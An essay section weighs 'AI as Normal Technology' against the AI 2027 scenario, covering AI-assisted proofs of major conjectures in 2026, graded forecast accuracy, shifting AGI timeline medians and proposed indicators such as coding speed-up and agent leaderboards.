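"AI as Normal Technology" was wrong about discovery. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's October post "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", the proof dates from 18 October. A day later it had also been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled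 the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only the year before.

In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize Problems. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Karger and colleagues' experts gave AI a 60 per cent chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which amounts to only about 6 per cent a year if they thought every year equally likely.

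"Quantifying the mathocalypse", a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which can be easier to search for than proofs, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

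The claim has failed for mathematics, more than two years before its date, though the joint statement doesn't define "science" or make clear whether mathematics counts. Mathematicians had sought some of these results for decades, so it would be odd to deny that finding them was discovery. The work can also be called independent even though people posed the conjectures, since most human mathematicians work on problems that someone else posed.

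The prediction may still hold for biology or materials science, where new ideas have to be tested by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that laboratories can build strong AGI alone, mainly because it would need long feedback from the real world. A mathematical proof needs no such feedback, so the speed limits they describe should matter least in mathematics. Rapid progress there is therefore consistent with their argument, but it also shows how fast AI can advance without outside constraints. Much then depends on whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like medicine. So far, models have done poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a new training method.

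### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in February 2026 by calculating a "pace of progress" for each prediction. A pace of 1 means that events kept to the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged over categories to keep these from dominating the result. A simple average of the 15 would have been 0.75.

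The individual predictions behind the total varied widely in accuracy. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 2.5 percentage points by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted a rise of 13. The length of coding tasks that models could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

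Independent forecasters similarly overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81. Respondents also predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue. This is some evidence against the idea that test scores always run ahead of commercial use. However, revenue measures what customers pay, and a firm can pay for AI well before it benefits from it.

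Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, reviewed the scenario in spring 2026 and gave most weight to the speed-up of AI research, since the rest of the story depends on it. The group had estimated that this speed-up was progressing at just 17 per cent of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure understated progress, because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in April 2025. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the scenario had research going from 1.15 to 1.30 times its normal speed, and it really went from 1.05 to 1.18, the increase would be nearly as large as predicted, but 1.18 is only a fifth of the way from 1.15 to 1.30. Newman accepted the point and corrected his post.

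Newman and the group also interpreted the revenue figures differently. OpenAI and Anthropic then had combined annualised revenue of about $60 billion. Lifland thought this outweighed any number of stories about firms struggling to fit AI into their work. Newman agreed that the sum was extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought it was small compared with what the benchmark scores would imply, which suggested that the obstacles to adoption were real. Revenue has since stayed roughly in line with *AI 2027*, which has its leading company reaching $55 billion in 2026. Fortune's December article "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating" puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion.

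By August the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the improvement came from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one on SWE-bench. It recorded its largest error on public attention to AI, where the survey it had chosen showed no increase. It also judged that China had not "woken up" as the scenario described, though its estimate that Chinese models would trail by about six months was close to the measured gap of seven.

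AI's contribution to the pace of progress then went from the weakest item to the strongest. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models to calculate that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. The reversal took nine months and reflects how the speed-up is measured as much as actual change, because nobody can observe the speed-up directly. Both the 17 per cent and the five months rest on informed guesses.

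### Timelines that lengthened and then shrank

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists its forecasters' past median dates for AGI, which here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row below applies the shift of about 18 months reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

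| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Larsen's median also moved later during 2025, from 2031 to 2033. The forecasters had corrected errors in their model, and progress had been slower than in the scenario. In early 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier because coding agents were improving faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in July that AI would probably take over AI research completely by the end of 2028. By November the whole team expected an AI that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, and its members put the chance of AGI by the end of that year at between 35 and 65 per cent.

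The recent forecasts are not quite comparable with the old ones, because since August the group has assumed that developers go as fast as the technology allows, with no government intervention. Its earlier forecasts varied in this respect. Even so, Lifland pushed his median back by four years within seven months, then moved his forecast sharply earlier within a year. Swings of that size are reasonable responses to new evidence, but they are also a reason not to plan around a single date.

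Others have changed their views less. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and contain no evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that outdoes experts in every field. People who expect slow progress usually think that this step needs data from outside AI research, so the findings give them no reason to change their minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50, though they agreed that this was not a large difference.

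### Measures that could tell the futures apart

Many results fit both views because both imply that AI will behave normally until shortly before strong AGI. Suppose steady employment in 2026 was 95 per cent likely on the normal-technology view and 85 per cent likely on the fast one. Someone who began with even odds and then saw steady employment should give the normal-technology view a probability of only 53 per cent. Newman first wrote that the two views make the same predictions until strong AGI. After Lifland objected that there would then be no evidence to look for, Newman softened this to say that they don't differ much. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear before strong AGI, but worries that people will miss it because no single result will be decisive.

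The speed-up of coding at AI companies could be more informative. In its August forecast the AI Futures Project assumes that the gain over unaided work doubles at regular intervals. If programmers now work *u* times as fast with AI, and the gain doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months they work

1 + (*u* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

times as fast. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a twofold speed-up in August 2026 and a doubling time of five months. He thought a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI at about 20 times. These numbers imply roughly tenfold by the end of 2027 and 20-fold in spring 2028. A speed-up still near three at the end of 2027 would count heavily against the fast scenario.

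This measure cannot settle much until someone runs better trials, because its starting point is so uncertain. Kokotajlo's evidence ranged from METR's trial, which he read as setting a lower bound of 1.04, to a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a factor of 4.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measuring the present to making predictions. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) began as a way to run many tests of AI agents under common conditions. In September 2025 they planned to turn it into an early warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They regard capability as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, so crossing such a threshold would not prove them wrong. They acknowledge, however, that it would test their claims about other barriers much more severely. If HAL showed that agents could reliably do most of an insurance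 office's work, researchers could track how long insurers took to reorganise. A ten-year delay would support slow diffusion far more strongly than any failed benchmark, while a one-year delay would be hard to reconcile with it.

The two teams wrote in Asterisk that they were working together on such indicators. The most useful ones would pair a measure from inside the laboratories with one from the wider economy, because the two may move at very different speeds.
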